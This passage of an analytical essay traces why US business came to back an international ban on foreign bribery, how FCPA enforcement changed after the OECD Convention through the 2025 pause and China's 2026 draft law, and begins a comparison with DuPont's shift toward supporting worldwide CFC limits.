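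The Senate passed a version of the bill by voice vote in November 1981, but it stalled in the House. Timothy Wirth, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, held four days of hearings and refused to send it to the floor. *Amending the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1984) records that Chafee's bill came back in February 1983 under a new number. Its supporters in the House tried to bypass Wirth by attaching similar changes to trade bills before another committee. In 1986 the Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and other large business groups backed one such attempt, and John Dingell, whose committee had jurisdiction over the FCPA, tried to block it.

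Congress finally passed a compromise in 1988, mostly on the House's terms, as part of a large trade law. It replaced "reason to know" with "knowing", but defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that an agent would pay a bribe. The law gave companies clearer permission to pay for "routine governmental action", and a defence if the host country's written law allowed the payment. It also ended criminal liability for accounting mistakes that weren't deliberate. The SEC kept its role, and Congress left out the "material" standard that business had lobbied hard for.

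Congress also told the president to negotiate an OECD agreement under which other members would ban foreign bribery, and to report back on progress. It was responding to companies that had complained for a decade that they were the only ones bound by such a ban.

### Why repeal failed

American business had allies in the White House and a majority in the Senate, but after ten years it had won little. Gutterman and Brewster give different explanations.

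Gutterman argues that no legislator could defend bribery in public. Many might have preferred a weaker law, but the obvious argument for one was that American companies needed to pay bribes too, and after Watergate no politician wanted to say so. Fritz Heimann, who chaired the American branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, told her that "you simply couldn't get representatives or senators to vote to repeal it".

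Her best evidence is how the law's critics talked. Bill Brock, Reagan's trade representative, wrote that changing the law was "politically ... a hot potato". Chafee repeatedly assured his own hearings that he was not condoning bribery. An executive from Enserch, an energy company, stated for the record that his firm opposed bribery, then complained that the political atmosphere forced him to say so. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt report that firms also feared bad publicity if they seemed to favour bribery. The way Congress voted also fits. A voice vote in the Senate left no record of who had supported Chafee's bill, and after years of failing as separate bills, the 1988 changes passed as six pages of a law of about four hundred.

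But the Senate did pass Chafee's bill, whose supporters could say in public that they were clarifying a confusing law. The bill died because a few House Democrats controlled the relevant committees, and with different chairmen it might well have become law. Gutterman's argument therefore explains why there was no open repeal bill better than it explains why this bill failed.

Brewster accepts that moral feeling mattered but doubts that it could have protected a costly law for twenty years. In her account, the executive branch kept companies' costs low by rarely enforcing the law. The two agencies brought only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996. In the first five years they prosecuted one company for bribery abroad, and it paid a $50,000 fine. Business lawyers called the law a "sleeping dog". The Reagan administration could give companies much of what they wanted from Chafee, such as light monitoring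 and gentle settlements, without a vote in Congress.

She also thinks legislators got a foreign policy benefit for the cost. Senator Frank Church, who led hearings on payments by multinational companies, said that his concern was "not a question of private or public morality" but foreign policy. Bribes by American companies had brought down friendly politicians and seemed to confirm what communists said about capitalism. Even a rarely enforced law could let the government say that it condemned bribery.

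Most companies in the GAO survey reported little or no effect, which supports Brewster's view. But over 30 percent of the companies with foreign business reported losses, even though there had been almost no prosecutions when the survey took place. Almost all of those companies said the law had discouraged foreign buyers and agents from dealing with them, which could happen without any prosecutions. The accounting costs didn't depend on bribery prosecutions either. If weak enforcement had made the law harmless to business, the largest business groups in the country would probably not have kept lobbying against it until 1988.

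Weak enforcement also doesn't prove that officials held back to help exporters. Brewster regards business complaints as at least one cause, which is plausible because Reagan's appointees openly doubted the law. Randall describes more ordinary obstacles: the evidence was often in another country, and employees who knew about a bribe could refuse to testify. Officials also sometimes chose to hold back for reasons that had little to do with trade, as when the Justice Department decided that a $13,000 bribe was too small to pursue.

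Gutterman's explanation fits 1979 better. The task force retreated within days or weeks of public exposure, and the law was too new for anyone to be confident the government would never enforce it. Both explanations probably hold for the 1980s, because embarrassment made open repeal difficult and weak enforcement made it less urgent. Their predictions would have differed only if the government had enforced the law vigorously while foreign rivals were still free to bribe. Brewster would then expect Congress to give in to business, and Gutterman would expect the law to survive. That situation never arose, because serious enforcement began only as negotiators were concluding the treaty.

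### Why companies turned to a treaty

Gutterman finds strong business support for an international ban from at least 1994, and she thinks the failure to weaken the FCPA is enough to explain that support. The order of events supports her, but a defeat in 1988 doesn't fully explain a campaign in the mid-1990s. Other changes had made a treaty more valuable to some companies.

The clearest case is General Electric (GE). In 1992 it settled charges that it had paid $11 million in bribes to sell aircraft engines to the Israeli government. The sale brought in $300 million, and the penalties came to $68.5 million, by far the largest under the FCPA until then. Jack Welch, the chief executive, reportedly came to see corruption as a quality problem, like engine failure, that the company needed systems to catch. GE then wanted its competitors, both foreign and American, to follow the same rules.

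The law had applied to GE for 15 years before it became expensive for the company in 1992, which made extending it to competitors worth more. Other motives could also explain GE's actions. GE had promised to stop bribing and needed to protect its reputation, and a company with good engines might do better in a market without bribes. Foreign competition alone doesn't easily explain why GE wanted stricter treatment of American competitors.

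Most of the companies that came to support the treaty had never faced a prosecution like GE's. For them, the money already spent on compliance, which repeal in 1994 would not have returned, may have mattered more. By 1981 about 90 percent of the companies in GAO's survey had written codes of conduct covering matters such as improper payments. Of those that had reviewed their accounting controls because of the law, more than three-quarters had changed them. Some managers had also come to like the ban. Randall quotes executives who found it a convenient excuse not to pay, and who thought that anyone who paid once would have to keep paying.

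These markets were also growing. In 1993 the Clinton administration drew up an export strategy that concentrated on emerging economies, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and the Chinese economic area. According to *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1994), many of these were among the most corrupt countries in the world. American companies competing there for contracts for power stations and telephone networks would lose more business than before to rivals who were free to bribe.

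GE and like-minded companies worked through two organisations. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies from many countries, had promoted a voluntary code against bribery since 1977, but the code applied only to companies that chose to adopt it. In the 1990s GE took a leading part in the organisation, which began lobbying governments for a binding treaty. The other was Transparency International, founded in the early 1990s by Peter Eigen, a retired World Bank official, and several colleagues. American companies helped to support it. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt describe it as a collaboration between business interests and people who wanted to reform governments, which is close to Yandle's coalition of Baptists and bootleggers inside a single organisation. (Rose-Ackerman sat on the board of its American branch.)

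### Why reluctant governments signed

For about twenty years, the United States had been asking other governments to ban foreign bribery, with little success. Negotiations at the United Nations broke down over Cold War disputes and over whether to count all payments to South Africa's apartheid government as illicit. The OECD adopted a general principle against bribery in 1976 but did nothing to follow it up. In trade talks, other countries either said that corruption was not a trade issue or wanted better access to the American market in return.

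Germany, France and Britain had an economic reason to resist a ban on foreign bribes, since their companies might lose arms and construction contracts. Some officials also thought that bribes made competition with the Americans fairer, because American companies had help from their own government that a ban would leave in place. Swedish diplomats told a World Bank official that it was all very well for the United States to forbid bribes when the White House and American embassies pressed foreign governments to buy American products. A senior French official made a similar argument about Pentagon subsidies to American arms makers.

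As late as 1997, Randall saw no concrete progress. She noted that Canada had signed several declarations against foreign bribery but, according to the Canadian press, continued to ignore the practice. She suggested that the United States might do better to help poorer countries stop their own officials from taking bribes. The OECD Convention opened for signature that December.

One change was that bribery scandals in several European countries, including Italy, Germany and France, made corruption an election issue in the 1990s. Michael Gadbaw and Timothy Richards, whom Brewster cites, attribute France's support for the OECD's first recommendation against bribery, in 1994, to its government's fear of looking soft on corruption at home. Signing an international agreement also let a government show it was responding to a domestic scandal while putting off the question of which companies to prosecute.

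Expert opinion had changed too. In the 1960s, political scientists including Samuel Huntington and Joseph Nye had argued that bribery could help poor countries develop by helping businesses get around rigid bureaucracies. The World Bank regarded corruption as a political matter, and its rules required staff to judge projects only on economic grounds. By the 1990s, economists had more evidence that corruption held back development, and Bank staff had seen their own projects fail in corrupt countries. In 1996 the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a "cancer" and an economic problem. It became much harder for European ministers to argue that bribes paid in developing countries did no harm.

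Because the United States had kept pressing the issue at the OECD, negotiations were already under way when the scandals broke. They progressed from the 1994 recommendation to another in April 1996 that members stop allowing tax deductions for bribes, and then to a binding treaty. Daniel Tarullo, the chief American negotiator, worked with Transparency International to build support.

Governments still feared banning bribery before their competitors did. If France banned bribes and Germany delayed, German companies would take the contracts. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Convention would take effect only after ratification by five of the ten largest exporting members, which together had to account for at least 60 percent of the ten countries' combined exports. No large exporter would have to give up bribery under the treaty while most of the others continued. Governments that had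 not yet adopted the rule thus also wanted a level playing field.

The clause dealt with ratification, and a country could ratify without enforcing. Brewster writes that scandals and lobbying pushed governments to join, "if not rigorously implement", the Convention. A government that expected to enforce it lightly gave up fairly little by signing.

### What business lobbying contributed

Thirty-five chief executives wrote to the Senate in support of the Convention on 28 May 1998, five months after it opened for signature, when the negotiations were over. They urged quick ratification and warned that some other parties were less committed and "likely to use a delay in US ratification to undermine it". They wanted the United States to comply early so that it could insist that others comply as well.

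This is what one would expect from companies whose main concern was their foreign rivals. Most of the signatories were already subject to the FCPA, so ratification would change little for them, and their letter was largely about what other countries would do. The signatories included Ingersoll-Rand, whose executive had asked Congress 17 years earlier to let the president suspend the bribery ban, as well as Boeing, Phillips Petroleum and Textron, all of which had faced SEC enforcement actions over questionable payments in the 1970s.

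Congress needed little persuading by then. The Senate approved the Convention by the end of July, with support from both President Clinton and Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative senators. The House Committee on Commerce's *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998* (1998) presented the implementing law as a way "to improve the competitiveness of American business". In 1981, business groups had cited competitiveness as a reason to weaken the FCPA. The Convention entered into force in February 1999.

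It is harder to tell how much companies did to bring about the treaty. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt call the support of the American government and American business politically crucial. Brewster also credits the International Chamber of Commerce and Transparency International with a large part in persuading European governments. Much of her evidence for this comes from people involved in the campaign, including interviews with Gadbaw and Frank Vogl, who wrote a book about the anti-corruption movement. They were well placed to know what happened, but participants tend to remember their own efforts as important.

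The American government had wanted an agreement since the 1970s, when most companies were fighting the law or keeping quiet. Congress ordered the OECD negotiations in 1988, before GE changed its position. Congress was responding to business complaints, so companies helped create the demand for a treaty even while they were mainly asking for something else. But for years American pressure alone produced no binding agreement.

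The treaty became possible in the 1990s, when European scandals, the new research and the business campaign coincided, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most. The scandals seem the most likely of the three to have been decisive in Paris and Bonn, where governments answered to their own voters and had good reason to distrust American exporters. Corporate lobbying probably helped by giving those governments some assurance that large companies could live with a ban. The International Chamber of Commerce was better placed to give that assurance than an American lobby would have been.

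The most important contribution of business in Washington may have been to stop resisting the foreign bribery ban. In the 1980s, American negotiators had to ask other countries to adopt a law that the leading American business groups were trying to weaken. By 1997 those groups supported it, and European governments could no longer expect the United States to drop the ban if they waited long enough.

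## What the bribery treaty did to competition between US and foreign firms

After the OECD Convention, the United States began to enforce the FCPA in earnest, and foreign companies paid most of the largest penalties. Brewster counts 428 cases from 1997 to 2016, compared with 40 in the previous two decades. The ten highest fines averaged under $10 million in the earlier period and $484 million in the later one. Foreign companies paid seven of the later ten, led by Siemens of Germany ($800 million) and Alstom of France ($772 million). The smallest of the later ten, $338 million from the French engineering company Technip, was more than twice the total of the earlier ten, even after adjusting for inflation.

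Brewster argues that the treaty made this change possible by letting American prosecutors charge foreign companies as well as American ones. In her account, US bribery law then put American companies at less of a disadvantage, so the government could enforce it without losing their support. The treaty's designers had instead expected each government to prosecute its own companies, but most governments prosecuted very few.

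### How foreign companies came within reach

The FCPA had always covered foreign companies that listed shares on an American exchange, but in 1977 few did. In 1983 the SEC extended it to companies whose shares traded on American exchanges through depositary receipts, dollar certificates that represent foreign shares. By 1997 almost every major multinational had either shares or depositary receipts listed on an American exchange. Prosecutors therefore had jurisdiction over many of the companies that competed with American exporters, but they rarely used it because foreign governments obstructed them.

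Before joining the Convention, those governments could threaten to retaliate if the United States prosecuted their companies for conduct they still allowed. Once they had joined, they could no longer dismiss the American law as a peculiar moral crusade. They also agreed that a country can prosecute if any part of the offence took place on its territory, and the official commentary says this doesn't require "an extensive physical connection". In 1998 Congress extended the FCPA to any foreign company that does something in the United States to further a bribe. According to Griffith and Lee, passing the money through an American bank can be enough.

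American prosecutors also needed evidence from abroad, such as a company's internal papers, and before the treaty other OECD governments had refused to help. The Convention obliges its parties to assist one another. It also resulted in each country having officials responsible for investigating foreign bribery, and American prosecutors could telephone them. Some of these officials passed on evidence quietly, because helping the United States prosecute one of their own country's companies is unpopular at home.

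A gas project at Bonny Island in Nigeria produced several of the largest cases. French investigators looking into Technip's payments to Nigerian officials tipped off the Americans about Technip and the American company Halliburton. Halliburton and its former subsidiary KBR settled for $579 million in 2009, and Technip for $338 million in 2010. Two Japanese companies, JGC and Marubeni, settled for $219 million and $54.6 million over the next two years. Companies from the United States, France and Japan thus paid under one American law for bribes in Nigeria. They were partners there, but a law that binds all of them also matters when they bid against each other.

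Home governments came to be able to do little to protect their firms from American prosecutors, as the case of the arms maker BAE Systems shows. British authorities shut down their investigation of the company for political reasons, but American prosecutors built a case on what the British had found, and BAE paid $400 million in 2010.

Countries now often coordinate large bribery cases. An OECD study, described by anticor.world (2026), examined 31 cases that two or more countries resolved together between December 2008 and March 2026, beginning with Siemens. The countries settled at roughly the same time in 21 of them, and the 31 cases led to sanctions against at least 74 entities.

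### Other explanations for the rise

Brewster's annual counts show that more than 80 percent of the 428 cases date from 2007 or later, at least nine years after the Convention opened for signature. A comparison of two twenty-year periods does not show this timing.

| Years | FCPA cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1996 | 40 | 2 |
| 1997–2000 | 12 | 3 |
| 2001–2006 | 64 | 11 |
| 2007–2016 | 352 | 35 |

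Bribery investigations take years, but a delay this long may have other causes too. The most important is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The Act required listed companies to report on their internal financial controls and made executives personally liable. Companies checked their books, found bribes, and often reported them, hoping for leniency.

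Brewster agrees that Sarbanes-Oxley almost certainly contributed to the spike in the 2000s, but she thinks it sped up a rise in enforcement that had already begun. There were about a dozen cases in 2001, and no earlier year had more than five. This is good evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't start the rise, but weaker evidence that the treaty caused the much larger increase after 2006.

The Act also applied to foreign companies listed in the United States, so it can explain some of the foreign cases, but not why foreign governments handed over evidence or stopped defending their companies. The treaty therefore seems to better explain why the United States could prosecute foreign companies than why it brought so many cases.

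US enforcement also seems to have increased before the treaty was concluded. Brewster says the government opened more than 75 investigations in 1998, the year after negotiators concluded the treaty. But an article she cites for the figure appeared in the *National Law Journal* in March 1997, months before the negotiations ended. It also reported that the Justice Department, which had previously left bribery cases to a few specialists, now allowed all its fraud prosecutors to take them. Officials may have expected a treaty and prepared for it, or the Clinton administration may have cared more about bribery than its predecessors had.

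Griffith and Lee mention a later cause, the government's interest, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in the money behind international crime. The legal scholar Mike Koehler, whom they cite, emphasises prosecutors' incentives. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company pays a penalty and promises reforms, and the government eventually drops the charge. Koehler argues that such agreements help sustain a lucrative enforcement programme. The agreements probably made large cases easier to finish against both American and foreign companies.

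### Whether American companies gained

Justice Department officials said that they prosecuted foreign companies partly to help American ones. Alice Fisher, then an assistant attorney general, told lawyers in 2006 that the department was enforcing the law "because it is good for U.S. business". In 2010 Lanny Breuer, who held the same rank, said that more than half of its corporate settlements over the previous five years had involved foreign companies or their American subsidiaries.

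Some critics think the department went further and favoured American companies. Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis found that foreign companies paid higher penalties than American ones, even after accounting for the size of the bribe and whether the company had reported itself. Their study didn't control for the quality of the evidence or whether senior executives were involved. Brewster doubts that prosecutors discriminated, noting that most FCPA cases were still against American companies or their foreign subsidiaries.

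Fines measure legal risk and don't show who won the contracts. Better evidence that the treaty levelled competition would be American companies winning business they would previously have lost to bribes. Studies of trade come closer to this. Basarik Kasap's *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention* disputes the common fear that the Convention harms exports to corrupt markets, and stresses that ratifying the treaty is different from enforcing it.

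How much an American company gained from the treaty probably depended on its competitors. A company bidding against Siemens after 2008 faced a rival that had just paid $800 million over bribery and had good reason not to bribe again. A company bidding against a Chinese state-owned firm, or a European firm with no American ties, still had to follow rules that its rival did not. It was also worse off than in 1985 in one respect, because the US government had begun to enforce the law.

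Strict enforcement was expensive even for companies that prosecutors never charged. Avon, Walmart and Weatherford together expected to spend more than $456 million on lawyers for internal investigations and compliance. In the earlier model, a company earned 45 under lax enforcement at home and 48 under a universal rule, with a compliance cost of 2. If strict enforcement raised that cost to 6, it would earn 44 even with every rival bound. An American company could therefore get the treaty it had asked for and be slightly worse off than when the law was rarely enforced.

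### The claim of a second round

Griffith and Lee argue that American prosecutions gave foreign companies the same motive American ones already had to extend anti-bribery rules to their competitors. Siemens had to stop paying bribes worldwide to satisfy American prosecutors, while rivals in Germany and nearby countries had too little connection to the United States for the FCPA to reach them. Siemens had almost no hope of getting the American law repealed, but Germany had its own ban, dating from the treaty. If German prosecutors enforced it, Siemens's German rivals would have to stop bribing as well.

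Griffith and Lee claim that companies in this position stopped resisting enforcement at home and sometimes even lobbied for it. Their advice is that the best way to get another country to enforce its anti-bribery law is to prosecute that country's companies under your own law.

The pattern across countries gives them some support. In 2018 Transparency International rated how actively each country enforced its ban on foreign bribery. Apart from the United States, nearly every country it rated "active" or "moderate" was home to a company that had reached a large FCPA settlement. Germany concluded 49 cases with sanctions between 2007 and 2017, though mostly against individuals.

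France did little at first, even after Technip, Total and Alstom had agreed to pay the United States about $1.5 billion between them. In December 2016, it created an anti-corruption agency and a way to settle cases with companies. Griffith and Lee treat France as a slower case of what their theory predicts rather than an exception to it.

Griffith and Lee's argument from timing is less convincing for Britain and Israel. They connect the UK Bribery Act, which took effect in 2011, with BAE's settlement the year before. But Parliament passed the Act in April 2010, only weeks after BAE pleaded guilty, so ministers must have drafted it before the settlement. The long investigation may still have influenced them. For Israel, Griffith and Lee point to the $519 million that the drug maker Teva paid in 2016, the year Israel also settled its first foreign bribery case. But the SEC announced Teva's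 settlement on 22 December, which left about a week for it to have any effect that year.

Griffith and Lee also use governments' actions to infer what these companies wanted. They offer no document, comparable to the 1998 letter from American chief executives, in which BAE, Siemens or Teva asked its government to pursue its rivals. Because they count acquiescence as well as lobbying, a company that said nothing fits their theory as well as one that campaigned. They also mention that foreign officials learned how to build bribery cases by working on them with the Americans, a simpler mechanism that could produce much of the same pattern.

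Japan is the hardest case for the theory. Panasonic, JGC, Marubeni, Olympus and Hitachi or their subsidiaries agreed to FCPA penalties between 2011 and 2018, yet Transparency International placed Japan among the countries with little or no enforcement. Griffith and Lee suggest that the penalties were too small to cause a shock, and that Japan lacked legal tools such as deferred prosecution agreements, which it introduced only in 2018. They also note that the ministry largely responsible for implementing the Convention also promotes Japanese business abroad. If that is the obstacle, support from the prosecuted companies may not be enough to change enforcement.

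By 2019, no company in South Korea had reached a large FCPA settlement. Griffith and Lee used the theory to predict that a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars would come first and Korean enforcement would follow. This is a better test of the theory than the earlier cases because Griffith and Lee stated the order of events in advance.

### How much other countries enforce

The number of countries that Transparency International rates as active enforcers of foreign bribery laws fell from seven in 2018 to two in its 2022 report, which suggests that American prosecutions did not set off a lasting spread of enforcement. The seven were the United States, Germany, Britain, Italy, Switzerland, Norway and Israel, which together accounted for 27 percent of world exports. Only the United States and Switzerland were still rated active in 2022, out of 47 major exporters, according to Compliance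 Chief 360's *Transparency International Foreign Bribery Enforcement at Historic Low*. The pandemic may have delayed some cases, but the drop is still hard to reconcile with growing pressure from business.

The OECD's figures look better, partly because they are running totals. Its *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) reports that by the end of 2024, governments had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction. Griffith and Lee counted 23 of 43 without a prosecution in 2017, so complete inaction has probably become less common.

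The recent trend is mixed. Parties imposed about 30 new criminal sanctions on individuals each year from 1999 to 2021, but about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Much of the growth since 2021 has come from cases against companies, which may reflect wider use of settlements. Some governments have also strengthened their laws. Australia, for example, made failing to prevent foreign bribery an offence in 2024 (OECD, 2025).

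Stronger bribery laws don't guarantee prosecutions. Belga News Agency's *OECD* describes how Belgium lengthened the time limit for prosecutions, widened corporate liability and protected whistleblowers after a critical review in 2013. Since then, it has convicted five individuals and sanctioned no companies. A Belgian exporter with no American ties therefore has less to fear from prosecution than an American one, even though both countries ban the same conduct.

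### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to pause FCPA cases until she had issued new guidelines. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* objected that the law kept American companies from "practices common among international competitors, creating an uneven playing field". Exporters had made the same complaint in 1981, and Trump chose the remedy they had wanted then, easing the restrictions on American firms. The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping* quotes him as saying of the law that "it sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster".

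The complaint had some basis, since China and many treaty parties barely enforced their bans. But the White House did not mention that foreign companies had paid most of the largest FCPA fines, and the pause in enforcement freed those companies from American prosecution too. An American company would benefit most when bidding against rivals that the FCPA had never reached. When it bid against a European company listed in New York, the pause relaxed the same restraint on both. By the White House's own figures, enforcement was also already below its recent average, with 26 actions in 2024 compared with 36 a year over the decade.

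New guidelines issued by Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche in June 2025 directed prosecutors towards bribery connected with drug cartels or national security, and away from routine business practices. Prosecutors were also to consider whether a bribe had deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. The guidelines said that prosecutors should not choose targets by nationality, but this test isn't neutral in practice. If a French company wins a contract from an American one by bribery, the case fits the test well. If an American company wins by bribery, there may be no American competitor that lost out. Prosecutors who followed the test closely would therefore be giving American companies an advantage rather than just removing a handicap.

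Cases resumed, and many of those that reached court were against individuals. In December 2025 a Texas jury convicted Ramon Rovirosa of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. He was among the first people charged under the FCPA in Trump's second term, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for December 2025*. The October 2026 edition lists two guilty pleas that month and a ruling that upheld a former investment banker's conviction over bribes in Ghana.

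The two guilty pleas are weak evidence of the government's current willingness to bring new cases, because both prosecutions began years ago. Prosecutors charged one defendant in 2013, a year after the aircraft maintenance company he had worked for settled, and filed a sealed complaint against the other in 2022 over contracts with Brazil's state mint. Companies haven't escaped penalties altogether. According to the 2026 listings in anticor.world's *Foreign bribery*, the American agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. That is a small sum compared with the settlements of the previous fifteen years.

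Critics think the damage goes beyond the pause. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause and staffing cuts weakened American enforcement and leadership abroad. McKenzie Carrier and Carothers (2026), in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, describe closed government offices and cancelled aid programmes. If the treaty worked mainly by enabling American prosecutions, as Brewster argues, a drop in enforcement by the Justice Department matters far more than a similar drop in a country like Belgium.

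The pause also bears on the dispute between Gutterman and Brewster about why the FCPA survived the 1980s. Trump weakened enforcement by order and left the statute in place, much as Brewster says the Reagan administration did. Gutterman's point also holds up, since the White House attacked "overenforcement" and didn't ask Congress to legalise bribery. But Trump complained about the law openly, so embarrassment seems to protect it less than it did after Watergate.

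Little public evidence shows how companies and business groups responded to the pause, or whether they had asked for it. Their interests probably differ. A company that loses contracts to Chinese rivals would gain from weak enforcement, while one that has already built an expensive compliance system would save less and might want its competitors to keep theirs.

Even companies that welcomed the pause had reason to be careful. The time limit for prosecuting a foreign bribe is generally at least five years, so a later administration could still prosecute a company for bribes it paid during the pause. The UK Bribery Act also covers bribes to private businesses, which the FCPA's ban does not. Companies subject to British law would still need much of their compliance work even if American enforcement stopped entirely.

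Other governments have not abandoned the treaty in response to the US pause in enforcement. The OECD reports that Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to join in 2025. Asking to join is easy, so actual cases are better evidence, and at least one company has had to pay over bribery despite the pause. In October 2026 a Swiss banknote-printing company agreed to pay Brazil about 69.2 million reais over improper payments to officials at the mint, having already resolved related conduct with Swiss authorities in 2017.

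### China's draft law

China is the largest exporter outside the Convention. It made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011, but Griffith and Lee found no reported charges against a Chinese company or citizen under that law as of 2019. They called China a "wild card" because their theory depends on private companies pressing a government, and in China the state owns or influences many of the companies that compete abroad. They thought that if Chinese companies kept winning contracts with bribes, enforcement by the rest of the world might not be enough to establish a common standard.

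On 28 August 2026, China's legislature released a draft law on cross-border corruption. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) describes it as the country's first separate statute on the subject. It was still a draft on 25 September, when the law firm expected the legislature to enact it within months. The draft covers bribes that Chinese companies and their subsidiaries pay abroad and bribes that foreign companies pay in China. Companies would have to run compliance programmes and report suspected violations to the authorities. A company without an adequate programme could lose its business licence, but other violations would carry only existing penalties under Chinese law.

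On paper, this would bring the rules for Chinese exporters closer to those for American ones, and in some respects make them stricter, since the FCPA does not require companies to report their own violations. Whether it levels competition depends on enforcement, which has been weak under the 2011 law.

The draft may also have little to do with business pressure of the kind Griffith and Lee describe. It deals at length with embezzlement, waste of state resources, and suspects who flee abroad with their money. These provisions look more like an extension of President Xi's domestic anti-corruption campaign, meant to stop managers from robbing the state, than a response to companies that want their rivals bound by the same rules.

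The draft would also forbid anyone in China to give foreign investigators evidence of cross-border corruption without official approval. Earlier Chinese laws already impose similar limits, so this would change little, but it would continue to block the kind of evidence sharing that made the big European cases possible. American prosecutors may have jurisdiction over a Chinese company whose shares trade in New York. But they would need the Chinese government's permission to get the kind of help that French investigators gave them over Nigeria, and that government may own the company.

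## Why US chemical producers came to favour worldwide CFC limits

Unlike a ban on bribery, limits on CFCs gave companies a new product to sell. Customers who could no longer buy the chemicals needed substitutes for their refrigerators and foams, and a few large chemical companies were likely to make them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for more than ten years before supporting a treaty in September 1986. By then it was already subject to a unilateral American rule, expected a stricter one, and had replacements it might sell, any of which could have changed its position.

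### The spray ban and the lost market share

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. CFCs were a bulk chemical, and DuPont's size let it make them more cheaply than its rivals. They were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers built plants near large markets.

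In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into research on the theory and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

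In 1975 Johnson Wax, which sold household products in spray cans, announced that it would give up CFCs. Other large companies followed, and as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk before any federal rule existed. The United States banned nonessential CFC propellants in 1978, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*. European governments rejected the American approach, and producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban.

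The American producers' share fell mainly because their home market shrank while the European one didn't. American spray makers had switched to other propellants, and shipping was so expensive that few of the lost sales can have gone to European CFC plants. This was unlike losing a power-station contract to a rival that pays bribes. Repealing the ban would probably have brought back few customers, and a worldwide ban on CFC sprays would have taken sales from the Europeans without returning many to DuPont. Some of the 20 percent was also due to Johnson Wax and worried shoppers, not to the rule.

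The damage to American producers lasted, though. They had more capacity than they could use, and for over a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but not enough to make the business properly profitable again.

### From resistance to support for a treaty

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits to other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban the chemicals. To resist, DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of companies that made or used CFCs. The Alliance needed little effort, because the public had lost interest once the sprays were gone, the Reagan administration disliked the EPA's plans, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent.

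DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes, after spending some $70 million on it in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. They might have competed if governments had restricted CFCs, but DuPont was not asking for that in the early 1980s.

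In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. But the hole revived public concern, and by the spring of 1986 environmental groups were calling for immediate cuts.

That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. Growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had by then more than made up for the decline in sprays. The two scientists found that further growth would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, came to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable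 unless the industry acted first.

The Alliance announced its support for international limits in September 1986. DuPont had worked to win over the Alliance's members, and waited for that announcement before making its own. In a position statement dated 26 September, DuPont wrote that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research continued. It said countries had to act together because the problem was global and because controls raised "significant trade and economic equity questions". DuPont still saw no immediate danger in current emissions but was concerned about future growth. It also wrote that companies could sell substitutes in volume in roughly five years, given the right incentives.

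Speaking for environmental groups at the treaty negotiations in December 1986, Wirth cited the industry's encouraging statements about substitutes in calling for an 85 percent cut by the end of 1992 (Wirth 1986). Falkner uses the term "technological power" for the influence companies have because they direct innovation and so shape what governments believe is feasible. DuPont had that power over CFCs. By saying it could replace them, it made limits look practical, but it then had trouble persuading others that the limits should be mild.

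### What the treaty required

European governments were slower to move. A *New York Times* report in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's digitised folder *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024) describes a February 1987 conference in Vienna that made little progress. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, accused some European governments and chemical companies of wanting the talks to drag on. He called a proposed 20 percent cut "totally unacceptable". West Germany was ready to seek a 50 percent cut, while Britain was at the other extreme.

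Governments settled on 50 percent in Montreal that September. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) sets the limits for the main CFCs in industrialised countries as percentages of each country's 1986 level.

| Twelve-month periods starting | Consumption | Production, including the extra allowance |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 110% |
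| July 1993 | 80% | 90% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 65% |

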